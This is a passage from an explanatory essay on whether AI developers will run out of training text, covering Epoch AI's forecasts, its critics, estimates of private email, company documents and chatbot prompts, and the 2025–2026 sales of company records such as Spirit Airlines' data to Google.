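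Private text had dropped out of Epoch AI's discussion by September 2025, when the data section of *AI in 2030* made no mention of messages, email or closed platforms. Epoch AI expected that training runs could use up public human text before 2030, and looked to multimodal data (images, video and audio) and synthetic data to fill the gap. On rough assumptions, multimodal data might increase the public stock tenfold or more. OpenAI alone had been generating about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, or about 36 trillion a year.

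The report also says that demand for human text might slow because developers now spend more of their computing power on training models to reason, which needs relatively little human writing. Epoch estimated that DeepSeek's R1 model used tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems with checkable answers to generate trillions of tokens for its own training. Epoch expected the most valuable new data to be specialized, such as hard programming problems and material on subjects that models know poorly.

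## Critics, omitted kinds of text and actual use, 2024 to 2026

The Associated Press covered Epoch's revised paper on the day it came out. O'Brien (2024), in *AI 'gold rush' for chatbot training data*, wrote that a lasting shortage of text would put pressure on companies to use "sensitive data now considered private", such as emails or text messages, or to rely on machine-written text. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that private text would delay the shortage by about a year and a half, and thought the delay would probably be shorter. The article mentions neither the estimate nor the doubts about it.

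The outside experts in the article did not discuss private text. Nicolas Papernot, a computer engineer at the University of Toronto, questioned how much the shortage mattered, since developers can also improve AI systems by training them for particular tasks. He worried more about training on machine-written text, which he compared to photocopying a photocopy. Selena Deckelmann of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, hoped that people would still have reasons to write for public sites as automatically generated "garbage content" spread.

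In Interconnects' *We aren't running out of training data*, Nathan Lambert, who helps build open language models, disputed that there was a general shortage. He granted that no large part of the textual web was left to scrape, but he expected the shortage to hurt small and open developers while OpenAI and Google found ways around it. He also cited indirect evidence, arguing that the big technology companies would not be spending record sums on equipment if they expected to run out of data.

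Lambert also estimated that OpenAI could collect 10 billion tokens a day from its own models, assuming ten million ChatGPT answers of 1,000 tokens each. This estimate was too low, since Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI was already generating 100 billion words a day. Lambert thought a larger system could produce a trillion tokens a day for about $5 million.

All of that text is machine-written, so the estimate doesn't affect Epoch's counts of messages and email. Lambert's point about access is more relevant. Villalobos and colleagues discounted private text because it is split among rival companies, and Lambert thinks this split favors companies that own a large platform or can pay for data from someone else's. He cited rumors that Reddit's data contracts cost about $60 million a year, although Reddit made up only 3.4% of Dolma, an open training collection he worked on.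 He thought the buyers were mainly protecting themselves against lawsuits.

### The claim that AI has used under 0.01% of all data

A much broader objection came from OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds tools for using private data without its owners handing it over. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* estimates that developers have trained, tested and deployed AI on less than 0.01% of all data, leaving more than 180 zettabytes (180 billion terabytes) unused. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) repeats the 0.01% figure.

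The total of 180 zettabytes is probably one year's data. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives projections of 182 zettabytes for 2025 alone and 871.5 for 2015 to 2025. Connected devices such as sensors account for 79.4 of the 182 zettabytes. Villalobos and colleagues discuss an earlier estimate of this kind, which covers everything that people and machines create, capture or copy in a year. They note that it does not separate text from images and video.

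That separation matters because text takes up so little space. An hour of high-definition video fills a few gigabytes, while a transcript of an hour's talk needs about 50 kilobytes. At Epoch's rate of 4 bytes per token, its possible total of 3 quadrillion tokens, public and private, would take up 12 petabytes, whereas 0.01% of 180 zettabytes is 18,000 petabytes. A developer could therefore train on every web page, post and message in Epoch's total and still have used less than 0.01% of the world's data. OpenMined's percentage may well be correct, but it can't be used to estimate how much text remains.

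OpenMined's better argument is that the kind of data matters. A medical model needs health records, which hospitals, insurers and patients hold separately. These records could be valuable even if they added little to the total number of tokens. OpenMined has an interest in this conclusion, since its mission is to open up non-public information, but the argument does not depend on the 180-zettabyte figure.

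Shen and colleagues propose training models on the phones and other devices where people keep their data. They build on federated learning, in which each device trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the resulting changes. Training on the device would get around end-to-end encryption. Assuming each smartphone generates about one gigabyte of data a year, they estimate that smartphones generated 33.1 exabytes (33,100 petabytes) over five years. A gigabyte of text would hold some 180 million words, about thirty times what a person says aloud in a year, so nearly all of the data must be something else, mostly photos and video.

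The computing side of the proposal is also optimistic. Shen and colleagues calculate that about 60,000 recent phones could match the 2,048 processors that DeepSeek used for its V3 model, but they compare only peak speeds. The phones would also have to exchange updates over ordinary networks. The researchers acknowledge that phone makers now design their chips for running models, not training them.

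Educating Silicon (2024) reached much the same conclusion about privacy as Epoch. The blog estimates that Gmail alone holds about 400 trillion tokens of text, but calls private data "clearly off limits to responsible private actors". It says techniques for training on private data without exposing it might exist one day, but expects large companies to stay away even then because one mistake would be so damaging to them.

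### Company documents

The 2024 paper gives no figure for the reports, manuals, contracts and spreadsheets that companies keep, and Epoch does not appear to have estimated them since. Educating Silicon also leaves them out, on the grounds that people write emails far more often than documents. It estimates that there are about 20 trillion tokens of private computer code, compared with 0.8 trillion of public code. At Epoch's growth rate, an extra 20 trillion tokens would delay a shortage by about two weeks.

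The argument from frequency is incomplete because documents are usually much longer than emails. A bankruptcy in 2026 allows a rough check. Spirit Airlines stopped flying in May, and Google won an auction for the airline's internal records. PPC Land lists their contents from the draft sale agreement, which covers 80,000 Microsoft accounts with email dating from 2018. SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026) gives much higher numbers, taken from a court filing released in November. Assuming 50 words per email, the last row of the table shows how long the average file must be for the files to contain as much text as the emails.

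| | Draft agreement | November filing |
|---|---|---|
| Emails | 100 million | 1.9 billion |
| Teams chat items | 500 million | 664 million |
| Stored files | 37.7 million | 91 million |
| Emails per file | 2.7 | 21 |
| Words per file to equal email | 133 | 1,040 |

Spirit Airlines' documents could hold more text than its email or far less. On the lower email count, the documents match the email if the average file is half a page long. On the higher count, the average file would have to be two or three pages, or about 6,000 words if Spirit's emails were as long as the Enron emails in Epoch's appendix. The two counts differ nineteenfold, perhaps because the larger one includes every recipient's copy. Many of the files are presumably images, spreadsheets of numbers or old versions of the same document.

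Even a large stock of documents would not change Epoch's forecast much. If the world's companies held 1,200 trillion tokens of text in documents, as much as Educating Silicon finds in all stored email, adding that to the indexed web, closed platforms and instant messages would extend the delay by about half a year.

### Conversations with AI systems

People now also write a great deal to chatbots. The 2024 paper mentions this only in passing, as one way models might learn from the world. According to OpenMined, ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users by mid-2025, who sent about 2.5 billion prompts a day. If the average prompt has 100 tokens, that makes 250 billion tokens a day, or about 91 trillion a year.

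The prompt length of 100 tokens is an assumption, and the yearly total is proportional to it. At 30 tokens the total would be 27 trillion, and at 300 it would be 274 trillion. A comparison with Epoch's first paper suggests that 100 is high for the words people type. It implies about 104,000 words a year from each weekly user, slightly above the top of the range that Epoch assumed in 2022 for everything an internet user writes. But some prompts contain a pasted article, email or program, which raises the average without adding new human writing. The number of prompts has probably grown since mid-2025, which would raise the yearly total.

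The model's answers belong with synthetic data and should be counted separately from what users write. At Lambert's 1,000 tokens per answer, 2.5 billion answers a day would come to more than 900 trillion tokens a year, ten times as many as users write. A company that reports the size of its chat logs without separating the two would make its supply of human writing look far larger than it is.

The 91 trillion tokens of prompts that OpenAI receives in a year are about twice the 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video on which Thinking Machines Lab trained its Inkling model, released in July 2026 (Willison, 2026). Added to the indexed web, though, a year of prompts would delay a shortage by only about ten weeks. Who holds the prompts matters more than how many there are, because OpenAI receives them in readable form on its own servers, so divided ownership and encryption are not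 obstacles.

### Which private text developers train on

Epoch expected privacy, law and divided ownership to keep most private text out of training. That still seems right for personal messages and email, since no major developer has disclosed training a general-purpose model on them.

Meta has the most to gain from training on private text. Educating Silicon notes that Meta reportedly used no user data for Llama 3 in 2024. Meta now lists its training data as publicly shared Facebook and Instagram posts, licensed data, synthetic data and people's interactions with its AI features. It does not list private messages or expressly rule them out. Epoch counted some of the public posts as closed-platform text, so Meta has begun to use part of that stock.

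Chats with AI systems are the clearest exception to Epoch's expectation. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe a common bargain in which a company offers a free or cheap chatbot and its terms of service let it train on the conversations. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both trained on consumer chats unless the user opted out, but excluded business customers' data by default.

Much of the recent growth in AI's use of private data involves no training. When someone connects ChatGPT to a company's Slack or Google Drive, the software finds relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. The model uses them to write its answer, but its weights don't change. The text becomes training data only if the provider keeps it and later trains on it. OpenMined cites such integrations as evidence that AI has not run out of data. These connections make existing models more useful, but they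 don't by themselves enlarge the training sets whose growth Epoch was forecasting.

### The market in company records

AI developers began seeking companies' private text in 2025 and have often bought it from businesses that were closing. The defunct company cielo24 sold thirteen years of Slack messages, emails and work tickets, according to a Forbes report quoted in beSpacific's *AI’s New Training Data*. SimpleClosure, a firm that helps startups shut down, opened a marketplace for such records in April 2026. It had handled more than 150 deals by October, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). The founder of one failed crypto startup received about $25,000 for its code and expected perhaps $15,000 more for its workspace data.

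Brokers approach healthy companies too. Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers, offered up to $300,000 for the internal records of the startup Warmly eight days after Warmly announced its sale to another firm. Warmly's founder refused, according to 财联社's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026). The same article reports that data deals handled by another firm, Protege, had reached at least $100 million for the year, up from about $30 million at the same point in 2025. WIRED reviewed pitches offering companies $350,000 to $1.8 million, according to Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026). The brokers also told companies that AI labs were spending more than $45 billion on private data, but sales pitches are poor evidence for that figure.

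The largest known sale is Spirit's, to Google for $10 million. Fortune (2026) puts Mercor's losing bid at $7.5 million. At the message lengths used earlier, Spirit's emails, chats and code hold between about 10 billion and 124 billion tokens, excluding stored files. The higher figure is less than half a percent of DeepSeek's 33 trillion. Google's price works out at roughly $80 million to $1 billion per trillion tokens. Lambert put the cost of generating a trillion tokens with OpenAI's GPT-4o model at $7.5 million.

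Buyers pay such prices for records of how people do their jobs, which the public web mostly lacks, rather than simply to make a training set bigger. For example, a complaint about a website that won't load might appear first as a ticket, then as an argument between engineers on Slack, and finally as a change to the code. Surge AI uses purchased records to build what it calls "reinforcement-learning gyms", simulated workplaces in which an AI agent practices tasks and the developer rewards success. Nick Heiner, who leads that work, said that one company's Slack history, if its conversations are varied and deep, can be worth more than another's Slack, email and calendars together. MIT Technology Review noted that no company had published tests comparing this material with the alternatives, so its value remains unproven, as does Epoch's assumption that private text is of poor quality.

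Epoch was also right to expect legal trouble, although in Spirit's case the objections changed the terms of the sale without stopping it. The flight attendants' union sued, and 121 members of Congress criticized the deal. *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the union withdrew its objection on November 9 after Google agreed to exclude medical data, drug test results, disciplinary records and identity documents. Google must also remove identifying details, let an independent assessor check the result, and not try to work out who wrote what. A federal bankruptcy judge approved the sale on November 17.

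A union with the means to go to court secured those protections, and most workers have no such union. In Washington state, lawmakers are pushing a bill that would stop employers from selling workers' emails and messages as training data. Wilkins (2026), in *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails*, reports that the ban would cover records with names removed, the kind Google agreed to use.
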